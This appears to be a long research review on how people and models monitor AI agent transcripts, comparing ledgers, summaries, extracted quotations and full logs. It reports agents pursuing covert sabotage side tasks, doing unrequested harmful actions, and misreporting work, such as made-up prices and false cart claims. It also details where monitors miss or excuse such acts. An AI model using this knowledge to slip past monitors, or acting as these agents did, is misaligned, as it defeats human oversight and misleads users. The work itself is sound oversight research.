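The most useful ledgers kept each action together with its details. Nagarajan and colleagues looked at 611 successful actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file. The narrative ledgers gave this detail alongside the action 71% of the time, and the form with seven headings did so 30% of the time. Most omissions came from grouping repeated actions, as in "14 meetings". People tired of writing would probably take the same shortcut.

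The researchers also removed one section at a time from form-based ledgers and had them read again. They had trained the writers of these ledgers on examples from a stronger model. Removing the list of actions lowered the AUC from 0.901 to 0.685, but removing the summary or the section on the surrounding facts did no harm. An organisation that has to shorten its form should therefore probably cut the summary first.

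A simple script can sometimes write the record. One script listed the agent's tool calls and extracted names, amounts and addresses. Where the logs recorded the exact details of every call, it scored 0.963 on the airline and shop's single-action rules, compared with 0.938 for the narrative ledger. On rules that combine several facts, the script scored 0.496, no better than chance. It left out the user's messages, so the judge often couldn't compare what the agent did with what the user wanted. A list of actions written by a person has the same weakness if it leaves out the user's request.

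Giving the small model the full action log as well as the ledger often made it less accurate, even though it lost no information. The AUC fell from 0.777 to 0.691 on office rules that combine several facts, and from 0.920 to 0.789 on the plainly worded airline and shop rules.

The order of the two texts is part of the explanation. These scores are for a ledger followed by the log. With the log first, they were 0.740 and 0.854. The model judged better when it read the short ledger last, though still not as well as with the ledger alone. On the office rules, the remaining difference could be due to chance.

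This seems to contradict the ECG experiments, in which students did better when they could keep the original recording. But people can use a description as an index and look up a step they doubt, while the model had to process the entire log every time. For people, the result is a reason to link each entry to its step, not to hide the transcript.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested a record that links every item to its source. Their software sorts a coding agent's history into requests, actions and responses, using fixed rules rather than a model. In one test, eight models read the history of 100 real sessions and tried to identify decisions that the user should check, based on what users had later objected to. Seven of the eight did better with the organised record than with the original history, although the average gain was only about 0.05 on a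 scale from 0 to 1. Many of these decisions were reasonable choices rather than misbehaviour, so the result is only indirect evidence about catching harm.

### Where ledgers lose

Ledgers did worse when the decisive evidence was in long files or command outputs. Nagarajan and colleagues had the small model look for sabotage in 159 runs by agents that operate a computer. The AUC was 0.770 with narrative ledgers and 0.896 with full transcripts. File contents and command outputs made up most of each transcript, and the ledgers left out much of this material. In this case, adding the full transcript to the ledger raised the AUC to 0.878. Whether the transcript helps or distracts a judge seems to depend on how much the description leaves out.

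The researchers examined 20 harmful runs that the small model caught when it read the transcript but missed when it read a form-based ledger. In eight, the ledger lacked the evidence. In six, the ledger contained the evidence but the model passed the run anyway, including one in which the ledger plainly stated that the agent had changed a salary. The other six had different causes, such as a harmful act that the researchers couldn't locate. In this small sample, a more complete ledger would fix fewer than half of the misses.

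Ledgers also did poorly when a rule depended on a message's content. For two rules, one against sharing private information and one against transactions or data sharing that the user hadn't requested, the average AUC was 0.559 with ledgers and 0.685 with full transcripts. An entry such as "Sent an email to the clinic" accurately records an action but doesn't show whose medical details were in the email.

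The small model made predictable mistakes when the telecom ledgers omitted who had acted. In 14 harmless transcripts, the ledger recorded that roaming had been switched on or off but not that the customer had done it. The model flagged 12 of these under the rule against agents enabling roaming, and none of the other 247 harmless transcripts. A human judge would have been misled too, because nothing in those entries pointed to the customer.

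Ledgers helped less when the judge had to detect sabotage in general, which is their most serious limitation for subtle misbehaviour. On the office transcripts, the small model's AUC was 0.560 with form-based ledgers, 0.662 with ledgers from specially trained writers, and 0.680 with the full transcripts. Ledgers were clearly better only on a set of calendar tasks. A judge with an explicit rule knows which entry to check. A judge looking for anything wrong can catch a problem only if the writer thought it worth including and the judge then notices it. Nagarajan and colleagues also didn't test agents that try to make the writer leave something out.

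### Listing the actions before the verdict

Nagarajan and colleagues also tested a single reader, which is closer to how a lone human reviewer works. They asked the small model to read the full transcript, list the actions relevant to the rule with their targets, amounts and outcomes, and only then give its verdict and score.

| Rules | Full transcript, verdict only | Full transcript, actions listed first | Ledger |
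|---|---|---|---|
| Office, several facts | 0.706 | 0.758 | 0.777 |
| Office, single action | 0.881 | 0.848 | 0.882 |
| Airline and shop, plain wording | 0.769 | 0.855 | 0.920 |

Listing the actions first raised the AUC on two of the three sets and lowered it on the other. In 2–5% of checks, the list grew so long that the model hit its output limit before reaching a verdict, and the researchers counted those checks as the lowest level of suspicion. When they excluded those checks, the model that listed actions first scored 0.772, 0.894 and 0.909, with no significant difference from the ledger on any set.

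So the writer and the judge may not need to be separate. A single reader that writes down the relevant facts first can do about as well, if it finishes. Some answers were left unfinished, and a person with 20 minutes for each transcript can also spend all of that time on the description.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order. The ordinary reader wrote nothing before its verdict, so the experiment compares listing actions with not listing them. No condition had the model give its verdict first and then list the same actions. The list also wasn't policy-blind, because the model had been given the rule.

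### Passing the evidence to a second judge

In extract-and-evaluate monitoring, which Ben-Levi and colleagues credit to Arike and colleagues, one model picks out suspicious parts of a transcript, and a second model judges only those parts. This tests whether a separate judge helps, but it isn't describing before judging, because the first model is already looking for suspicious material.

An early version from 2025 was a response to a mismatch between a monitor's scores and the evidence it quoted. The monitor, GPT-4.1-mini, read the reasoning and code of agents that were writing short Python programs while secretly pursuing a second task, and it supported its score with at least five quotations. It often quoted incriminating passages and then gave a very low score, for example because its reasoning treated the second task as part of the agent's instructions.

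At a false alarm rate of 1%, another copy of GPT-4.1-mini that was given only the quotations caught 18.2 percentage points more of the subtle cases than the next-best monitor, but did 0.3 points worse on the other cases. The first published figures were higher (31.0 points for subtle cases) because of a bug in the code. All the monitors had the same false alarm rate, so the corrected gain can't come from a lower threshold for flagging a case.

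Using a stronger judge helped more than changing the model that chose the quotations. The gain on subtle cases was 38.1 points with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and 27.8 points with a different model choosing the quotations and a second copy of GPT-4.1-mini still judging. For the two kinds of secret task that were hardest to catch, the first model often hadn't quoted the relevant passage, and no judge could make up for that.

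The experimenters also tried asking a single monitor for quotations before the score instead of after it, hoping that it would rely more on the quotations. This made no significant difference.

### Why order helped in one study and not in the other

These two studies seem to disagree about whether a single model benefits from writing first, most likely because they compared different things. The ledger study compared writing nothing before the verdict with writing a list. In the quotation study, the monitor had to summarise the agent's reasoning and think it over before scoring in both conditions, and only the position of the quotations changed. The quotation study therefore tests the effect of order more directly, and it found no benefit.

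The kind of record the models wrote probably mattered too. A list that includes targets and amounts can draw attention to a recipient the reader would otherwise have skipped. Quotations that the monitor selects as suspicious mostly repeat what it has already noticed. This monitor's main problem was excusing what it had noticed, so noticing more wouldn't have helped it much.

The verdicts also differed in how easily a monitor could excuse a run. If the rule forbids emailing anyone the user hasn't mentioned, and the list contains such a recipient, the verdict follows almost automatically. But a monitor that has to rate how suspicious a run is can always find an innocent explanation.

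A second judge may help because it never reads the first model's excuses and because it has a narrower job. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) divided many requirements among separate calls to the same model and got better agreement than from a single call with the same total budget. However, the second judge in the quotation study also had somewhat different instructions, so using a separate judge may not account for the whole gain.

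Using a second judge doesn't eliminate excuses either. Ben-Levi and colleagues tested extract-and-evaluate with six inexpensive models on 1,037 deliberately difficult harmful transcripts and classified 1,200 misses.

| What went wrong | Misses | Share of misses | Caught with added hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor never noticed the harmful act | 621 | 52% | 24% |
| It noticed only part of the act | 34 | 3% | 21% |
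| It described the act fully but accepted an innocent explanation | 273 | 23% | 23% |
| It recognised the act but scored it too low | 272 | 23% | 32% |

In about 45% of the misses, the monitor had the facts but didn't raise an alarm. That is close to the share of decision errors in Kundel and Nodine's early work on X-rays.

The added hints served as a partial description. Software linked steps that involved the same file, marked actions that affect security, and compared what the agent did with what the task allowed. With the hints, the monitors almost never failed to notice the harmful act, yet they caught only 24% of the cases they had previously overlooked. In most of the rest, they must have noticed the act but excused it or scored it too low. This is the clearest evidence so far that a better record can fix monitors' failures to notice harmful acts but leave most of their errors in judging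 those acts.

These monitors were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may produce fewer excuses. Some of the hints were also leading statements that the task hadn't authorised an action. Even with these hints, the monitors again passed most of the runs they had missed before.

### What might carry over to people

No published study appears to have tested whether these gains carry over to human reviewers. The failures are more likely to carry over than the gains. If a description leaves out an amount or doesn't say who changed a setting, a person who sees only the description lacks that information, just as a model would. The gains depend on how the reader handles a long text, which may be quite different for people and models.

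The biggest difference between these monitors and human reviewers is memory. When a second copy of a model judges the quotations, it has no trace of the first copy's deliberations. A person who writes a description before judging still remembers the agent's plausible explanation and their own reaction to it. An organisation that wants a separate judge would therefore need a second person, who would depend on what the first one wrote down. Having one reviewer write first is closer to listing actions or moving the quotations. Listing actions helped compared with writing nothing, while moving the quotations had no clear effect.

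People may also be reluctant to admit at step 200 that their first impression at step 5 was wrong. A monitor can stick to an early excuse for the agent's behavior too, but researchers can remove the excuse by starting again with a fresh copy of the monitor.

Fatigue also complicates the comparison. A monitor's performance declines within one long transcript but resets for the next, whereas a person's tiredness carries over. By the fortieth transcript, a reviewer may write "sent several emails" and leave out the recipient who mattered.

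## Descriptions written by machines for human reviewers

A model doesn't tire after dozens of transcripts, so an organisation might have one write every description and leave only the verdict to people. But some of the expected benefits of describing go only to the person who writes the description. Reviewers who fill in an entry for every action have to look at every action, and may put off the verdict while doing so. If they are given a finished description instead, they will probably look at less of the transcript than before, and can judge as they read.

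Reading someone else's observations can still help. Medical students and experts diagnosed photographs more accurately when researchers described the signs to them, and crowd workers who checked another person's rating and supporting passage did slightly better than workers who found their own passage. But in both cases the reader could see the whole original, which was only a photograph or a web page. Someone reading a machine's description of 800 messages mostly has to trust that it includes what matters.

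No published study appears to have compared reading a description of an agent transcript with writing one. The closest evidence comes from studies of how well people check an agent's work when given different kinds of help.

### Small errors in long records

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser. The interface lists every action the agent takes, summarizes groups of actions and keeps screenshots.

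In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in to correct the agent. The final result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer.

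One participant noticed that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Another believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart, although the cart held only two. A description based on that log would have repeated the mistake, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Participants also found the record repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. Many looked mainly at the final result, or checked further only if something in it seemed wrong. It therefore made sense to try a shorter account.

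### When the process looks reasonable

For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The cited text explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. The third listed the task's requirements, with ticks beside those the agent had met, and the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests to the museum. Participants judged whether the answer to a finished task was correct, and they could always open the full record.

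| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly (of 23) | Right answers judged correctly (of 12) | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 (39%) | 11 (92%) | 427 seconds |
| Cited text | 12 (52%) | 10 (83%) | 294 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 (65%) | 12 (100%) | 542 seconds |

Participants did best with the list of requirements on both wrong and right answers, so they weren't just rejecting more answers. But each kind of summary was tested on its own three tasks, and the errors in the list's tasks may have been easier to spot. Participants also spent the most time with the list. They opened the full record eight times while using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the cited text, so some of the list's advantage may have come from reading the record.

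Six of the 12 participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable", and another that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". They were judging the plan, but the errors were often in how the agent had carried out a step. For example, a plan to look up the ticket prices, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the cost of a pass is good even if the agent made up one of the prices.

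This is a problem for neutral narratives, because they present a run as a sequence of sensible steps. Subtle misbehaviour would fit into that sequence even better than a wrong price does. In Anthropic's audit, for instance, an agent described as investigating the memory problem, editing some functions and reporting success would seem to have made a competent repair.

Descriptions still need to include the agent's process, though. Several participants used it to find errors, including one who noticed that the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, as the task required. Some also found the list of requirements confusing because it was so detached from what the agent had done.

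A better remedy may be to include details that interrupt the narrative. One participant ranked the list first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. In the aquarium task, the decisive entry would be "The agent did not find a youth price and used an estimate." This entry is as neutral as any narrative but gives the reader something to check. Entries marked "not established" also give the reader something to check, provided that the model writing the description detects the gap.

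### More confidence, but no more errors caught

In the third study, 12 new participants compared the ordinary interface with one that combined the full record, highlighted evidence, a short prose summary, and a list of requirements and assumptions. Each participant judged four answers with each interface, two right and two wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

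The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report make it possible to work out where the four points came from.

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected (of 24) | 2 | 0 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

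Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with both interfaces. With the new one, they caught them somewhat faster but were also more confident about the 11 wrong answers they accepted.

That extra confidence could seriously weaken a review system. With the ordinary interface, participants were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so an organisation could have sent the doubtful cases to a second reader. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both. The numbers are small, and the effect on confidence could plausibly be anywhere from negligible to very large.

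Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks were partly responsible. The ticks came from the agent's own record, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. Each tick is a judgment, which a neutral description would leave out. Most participants didn't use the short prose summary, so this study can't show how much a narrative adds to confidence. Participants could also search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which a reviewer can seldom do with a day of an agent's work. Both may have hidden differences between the interfaces.

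### Understanding a run and catching misbehaviour

Better displays help people find facts about a run. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested a display that separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, and shows how long each part of the work took. Eight participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs, using AgentGUI for one and an ordinary dashboard for the other. With AgentGUI, they got 93% right instead of 80% and took 90 seconds per question instead of 145. One very low score with the dashboard accounts for part of the gain in accuracy.

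These participants had a great advantage over someone looking for misbehaviour, because each question specified what to find and they had guidance on where in the interface to look. A reviewer who opens the supplier transcript isn't given a question about R. Voss. That reviewer could understand the whole run, correctly explain which report the agent sent and why, and still miss the second recipient.

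A form with fixed questions narrows this gap, because "Who received the email?" is a comprehension question. The AgentGUI result therefore gives some support to forms with questions about particular facts, and to displays that make those facts quick to find.

An experiment by Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, comes closer to detection. They studied agents that rewrite their own stored procedures, which can break something that used to work. For example, an agent may improve how it ranks search results but drop the step that removes duplicates. Eighteen graduate students in software engineering each judged 60 of these updates. They saw the code changes for every update, along with three raw transcripts for some updates and a set of machine-written tests with the results for others.

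| What the students saw | Harmful updates flagged | Harmless updates passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes only | 57% | 52% | 95 seconds |
| Code changes and raw transcripts | 68% | 66% | 83 seconds |
| Code changes and tests | 85% | 84% | 61 seconds |

Overall accuracy rose from 54.8% with the code changes alone to 84.6% with the tests. The students flagged more harmful updates and passed more harmless ones, so they really did discriminate better. (Yi and colleagues also list error rates that don't add up with the figures in the table, but those improve too.)

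Unlike a neutral description, a test specifies a behaviour that the update should preserve, and its result shows the student whether the update preserved it. The automated system that used these tests missed 11% of the harmful updates and wrongly blocked 8% of the harmless ones in the larger set from which the students' updates came. The students did worse than this when they had the test results. They may have followed the tests most of the time and occasionally overruled them for bad reasons. Finding out whether people added anything would require looking at the updates that the tests got wrong.

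Neither the two experiments nor the Microsoft studies involved an agent that misbehaved. An agent that estimates a price has made an error, but it usually has no reason to hide the estimate. People who miss about half of such errors will probably do no better when an agent is trying to hide something.

### Confirming what the machine has already written

Reviewers who see a machine's answer before forming their own may drift towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. The calculator study by Adeniji and colleagues shows how this can make a machine's labels look better than they are. One of the researchers reviewed 90 transcripts with the automatic labels visible, and in 67 of them confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering each question. All 67 agreements on whether the final answer was correct came from these confirmations.

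The same may be true of the hardest question, whether the agent had really verified its work. The reviewer agreed with the automatic label in 67 of 81 transcripts. If those were the 67 confirmed in one step, the reviewer disagreed with the label every time they answered the question separately, and "agreed" includes every case in which they didn't object. The disagreements wouldn't prove that the labels confirmed in one step were wrong, since a reviewer has little reason to answer separately except to correct a label.

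Two other annotators later labelled 40 randomly chosen transcripts without seeing any labels. On whether the agent had verified its work, one matched the automatic label in 31 cases (kappa 0.28) and the other in 27 (kappa −0.18). Their kappa with each other was only 0.29. The first reviewer's kappa had also been 0.29, so seeing the labels didn't obviously inflate it, although that reviewer had chosen which transcripts to read, so the two sets differed. These results suggest that verification is hard to judge from a transcript, and that agreement given in one step is poor evidence for a label.

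The blind annotators did much better on plain facts. In all 40 transcripts, they agreed with each other and with the automatic label on whether the final answer was correct. In a separate set of calculator faults, they agreed on which number the agent then used in 32 of 35 cases, but on whether this counted as a "quiet replacement" of the faulty number in only 24 of 42. If a machine supplies part of the record, facts like the number used are the safest to give it, because a person can quickly confirm or correct them.

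Annotators in another study saw even more of the machine's assessment. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, reworded harmless requests until agents did something damaging that the user hadn't asked for. One model summarised each run step by step. A second read the summary, scored the run from 0 to 100 and explained the score. Three researchers then checked 166 runs that the second model had flagged. Their review tool showed the full transcript, the summary, the score, the explanation and a list of the supposedly harmful actions.

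The instructions told annotators to check first whether the listed actions had happened, ignoring words such as "malicious" in the machine's explanation. Annotators then decided whether the actions were harmful, whether the request had been innocent and whether the agent had acted deliberately. In 94.6% of runs, all three annotators gave the same answer about what had happened, and in 81.2% they gave the same answer about whether it was harmful.

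This is a good procedure for checking accusations. The majority of annotators upheld 132 of the 166 flags, or 79.5%. This figure is the precision, though Jones and colleagues call it the true positive rate. In about a third of the 34 false alarms, at least one annotator found that the harmful action hadn't taken place, so checking the summary against the transcript was worthwhile.

Annotators who start with a list of harmful actions only have to confirm them, which is far easier than finding them, and this partly explains the high agreement on facts. The annotators also checked 50 runs that the model had passed and found harm in one. That is reassuring, but they knew the model had called these runs harmless, and nobody reviewed the same runs without knowing that.

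Leaving out the machine's verdict reduces this problem. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of failed agent runs, 22 graduate students looked for the step that had caused each failure. A model gave them factual summaries to help them navigate the transcripts, without suggesting a cause, and they had to support their answers with evidence from the original transcript. Of these projects, this one comes closest to giving people a policy-blind description.

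Even with a neutral summary, the students disagreed a lot. Of the 310 pairs of answers about the same run, 40.3% named exactly the same step, and 38.1% named steps more than 20 apart. Every student had a summary, so there is no way to tell whether they would have agreed less without one. A failure may also have several defensible causes.

### What Docent does

Companies can already use models to read transcripts for people. One such tool, Transluce's Docent, looks for patterns across many transcripts. Transluce reports that in one set of hacking exercises, Docent found that agents kept calling software packages that weren't installed. Installing them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%.

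The user usually starts with a question. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a model reads each transcript and answers whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist and, if so, which ones and why. Another step groups the answers by cause. The model answers the question before it describes anything, and it describes only what is relevant to the question. This is efficient when the user knows what to look for, but the description isn't a neutral record of the run and won't mention unrelated misbehaviour.

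Docent's reports link their claims to evidence, which lets a reviewer check them. However, Transluce's *Docent Agent* warns that each step of an analysis can cite only the material it received directly. If a model summarises a hundred transcripts and a later step draws a conclusion from the summaries alone, the conclusion can cite the summaries but not the original messages. A reviewer has to trace the citations back through the earlier steps to see what an agent did.

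People can also shape what Docent looks for. According to *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk that covers Transluce's work, the tool turns a loose description of a behaviour into detailed criteria that experts can criticise. This is a good use of reviewers' judgement, because they can debate what counts as cheating before a particular transcript influences them. Docent is also useful for choosing which transcripts people should read, but the risk begins when a reviewer opens one with Docent's answer beside it.

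### Who should describe first?

Having a machine write the description and a person correct it takes the least work, but it is also the arrangement in which the person contributes least. Reviewers can correct a sentence that looks wrong, but if the description leaves out a recipient, there is no sentence to correct. Having two people read the same machine description doesn't solve this, because both start with the same omissions and their agreement will look like confirmation.

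To keep the reviewer's description as independent as possible, an organisation can hide the machine's description until the software has locked the reviewer's. The reviewer then goes through the differences. If only the machine recorded the copy to Voss, the reviewer returns to that step and adds it. A detail that only the reviewer recorded shows the organisation what its machine can miss. The machine's score stays hidden until the reviewer has dealt with the differences, since it would suggest which of them matter.

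That order saves no human time, so few organisations will use it for every transcript. As a compromise, software can copy out facts that need little interpretation, such as every recipient, payment, deleted file and changed setting, and link each one to its step in the transcript. The reviewer opens each link and writes what the action did and whether the user had asked for it. The reviewer still has to look at the transcript but doesn't have to do the tedious copying.

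An organisation can also have people write their own descriptions first for a random sample of transcripts and use machine descriptions for the rest. Comparing human and machine descriptions of the sample would show how often the machine leaves out something decisive.

The choice of model also matters. Yi and colleagues used models from five families both as agents and as test writers. For all five agents, the tests worked worst when a model from the agent's own family wrote them, perhaps because related models miss the same things. If descriptions have the same weakness, an organisation should have a different company's model describe its agent's work, and that model should probably also differ from the monitor that raised the alert.

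## What describing costs, and a trial that would test it

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published trial in which people reviewed agent transcripts with and without describing them first. The closest experiment, reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), asked people to approve or deny an agent's next action. It tested whether they notice when an action breaks a rule only because of something the agent did earlier.

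In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

Eighty unpaid volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful. Twenty people used each of four displays. The simplest gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original rule and a log of earlier events. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but joined the relevant ones in a short statement, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." This neutral, machine-written description appeared just above the decision buttons and didn't call the action a violation.

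The reported counts are enough to calculate discrimination (d′) and the threshold (c) for each display, pooling everyone who used it.

| Display | Harmful requests denied (of 120) | Harmless requests denied (of 120) | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 54 (45%) | 10 (8%) | 1.3 | 0.8 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 68 (57%) | 12 (10%) | 1.4 | 0.6 | 23 seconds |
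| Details, rule and log | 81 (68%) | 15 (13%) | 1.6 | 0.3 | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, joined | 91 (76%) | 17 (14%) | 1.8 | 0.2 | 33 seconds |

People with more information were better at telling harmful requests from the others, but they were also more inclined to deny requests in general. Most of the improvement came from having the facts. The joined statement may have helped further, but after adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated its effect as between 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals and 4 points more. A description that brings distant facts together should help most when a violation runs through several intermediate steps, but in those cases people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either display.

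This study didn't test describing before judging, because the participants wrote nothing and no task had more than 12 steps. It does show how easily such a test can be too small. Reliably detecting an 8-point difference would take about 460 harmful requests per display, and this study had 120.

### Minutes per transcript

A reviewer who spends time writing reads fewer transcripts. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three experienced data scientists checked the errors that AI judges claimed to have found in agents' runs. They took about 20 minutes per customer service run and 30 per data analysis run, even though they only had to assess the steps a judge had flagged.

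Reviewers take longer to find errors without help. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens. The researchers considered reading them from end to end without guidance too slow, so a model first suggested where the errors might be.

Suppose that a reviewer needs 20 minutes to read a transcript and give a verdict. A 300-word description takes seven or eight minutes to type at 40 words a minute, and the reviewer also has to look up names and step numbers, so describing might add ten minutes. Suppose also that 2% of transcripts are harmful and that describing raises the hit rate from 60% to 75%. An organisation with 100 hours of reviewer time could use it in three ways:

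| Procedure | Minutes per transcript | Transcripts reviewed | Harmful among them | Hit rate | Harmful found | Found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, verdict only | 20 | 300 | 6 | 60% | 3.6 | 0.036 |
| One reader, description first | 30 | 200 | 4 | 75% | 3.0 | 0.030 |
| Two readers, verdict only | 40 | 150 | 3 | 84% | 2.5 | 0.025 |

The organisation finds the most harm by skipping the descriptions and reading more transcripts, even though describing greatly improves each review. Describing makes each review take 50% longer, so it would have to raise the hit rate from 60% to 90% to find as much harm in the same time.

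But this assumes that the extra 100 transcripts are as likely to be harmful as the first 200. If reviewers start with the transcripts that a monitor scored as most suspicious, the later ones are probably less likely to be harmful. In this example, describing is the better choice if fewer than 1% of the extra transcripts are harmful.

Describing also looks better than adding a second reader when the organisation has to review a fixed set of alerts. With 200 alerts, of which 4 are harmful, single readers who only give verdicts need 67 hours and find 2.4 harmful cases on average. If they describe before judging, they need another 33 hours and find 0.6 more, or one extra case for every 56 hours. Adding a second reader takes 69 hours for each extra case.

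The figures for two readers assume that a flag from either one counts and, optimistically, that they miss things independently. Two readers also raise more false alarms. If each flags 5% of harmless transcripts, together they flag nearly 10%. Their combined d′ would be about 2.3, the same as for one reader who describes first and still flags 5% of harmless transcripts.

These hit rates are invented. The example only shows that describing can improve every review and still be a poor use of time, so a trial has to measure time spent as well as accuracy.

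### Tired reviewers

The example also assumes that reviewers work as well in the last hour as in the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens if they don't. An automatic guard scores each action an agent proposes, then either allows it or passes it to a person. The person's reliability depends on how many actions they have already reviewed:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

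A reviewer with a capacity of 50 is therefore 100% reliable for the first 50 reviews and 60% reliable after 70, and their reliability never falls below 20%. Turan applied this model to 125 hand-labelled actions. With a capacity of 50, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 72% of actions let 22% of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer was less tired when they came up.

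These results come from a model whose formula and numbers Turan chose, not from measurements of people. Any formula in which reviewers tire quickly enough would make it harmful to send them everything. The model is still useful for showing how much fatigue could matter. If writing descriptions tired people so much that their capacity fell from 50 reviews to 25, the lowest achievable share of dangerous actions getting through in the model would rise from 22% to 42%.

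Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some measured evidence of declining attention, though from a different task. It reports on 1,053 paid testers who did coding work with an agent that asked for permission to run commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one requested command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

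Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who approved requests quickly all along. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check. And the testers were trying to get coding work done, whereas a transcript reviewer's whole job is to look for problems. A smaller study of four software engineers, cited in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), also found that their engagement declined as a task went on.

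*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotating the people who oversee agents and deliberately adding friction at important moments. Having to write a description adds friction, which could keep reviewers alert because they can't click through it, or could exhaust them sooner. A trial can test this by recording each transcript's position in a reviewer's session and checking whether the hit rate falls faster for reviewers who write descriptions than for those who don't.

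### Five groups of reviewers

Describing before judging combines several changes that could each affect accuracy. Reviewers spend more time on the transcript, write about it, postpone the verdict and, in one version, don't know the policy while writing. A trial with five randomly assigned groups could separate the effects of these changes.

| Group | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | Reads the policy and the transcript, then gives a verdict |
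| Equal time | Does the same, but spends as long on each transcript as the people who write |
| Verdict first | Reads the policy and the transcript, gives a provisional verdict, writes a description, then gives a final verdict |
| Description first | Reads the policy and the transcript, writes a description, then gives a verdict |
| Policy-blind | Reads the transcript, writes a description, then sees the policy and gives a verdict |

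Four comparisons then answer four questions:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Equal time against verdict only | Extra time |
| Description first against equal time | Writing |
| Description first against the final verdicts of verdict first | Order |
| Policy-blind against description first | Not knowing the policy |

These comparisons work only if the groups are alike in every other way. The software should lock the description in all three groups that write one, because otherwise the policy-blind group would differ in two respects. Everyone should also get the same list of things to look for, such as recipients and changed settings. If only the describers had the list, they might do better because of the list rather than the describing.

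Reviewers in the equal-time group will want to move on once they have reached a verdict, so the trial needs some way to enforce the time. The software could match each of them with a describer and keep a transcript open for as long as the describer needed. Some would just wait for the time to run out, so the software should also record how much of the transcript they looked at.

Policy-blindness is harder to arrange, because a reviewer who has judged one transcript under a policy already knows that policy when reading the next. The researchers could draw each transcript's rule from a large pool, so that reviewers can't predict which will apply. One transcript might come with a rule about email recipients and the next with a rule about deleting files. A general instruction to flag anything unauthorised can't be hidden this way. The researchers could test that instruction separately in the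 other four groups, since organisations often want reviewers to notice harm that no specific rule describes.

### Transcripts with known answers

The safest way to know which transcripts are harmful is to take a harmless run and make a second version that differs by one harmful act, such as adding an extra recipient. Each reviewer sees only one version. The researchers can also tell when a reviewer flags the harmful version for an unrelated reason and misses the planted act.

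The runs in METR's MALT dataset that people checked and found harmless could supply some of the trial's harmless transcripts. The unchecked runs are less suitable because about 6% of them are expected to be mislabeled. If a trial used 2,700 unchecked runs as its harmless transcripts alongside 300 harmful ones, about 160 of the "harmless" ones would contain something worth flagging. The trial would count correct flags on those transcripts as false alarms, which would penalize the most perceptive reviewers.

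Experts should settle doubtful cases before the trial starts. *LongRCA Bench* reviewed 1,200 failed runs and excluded 60 because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence. A trial of describing needs a similar check, but it shouldn't drop cases just because they are hard to spot.

The harmful transcripts should include both obvious and subtle acts. Pilot reviewers who take no part in the trial itself could read the transcripts first, and an act would count as subtle if most of them did not flag it. The subtle acts should include harm in a single line, harm that shows only across distant steps, and acts that reviewers notice but tend to excuse, because describing will probably help with some of these more than others.

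Harmless transcripts are just as necessary. *From Review to Reuse* (2026), a study of people checking completed agent tasks, selected runs that contained an error. That gave participants something to find, but such a set can't show how often people would reject a good run.

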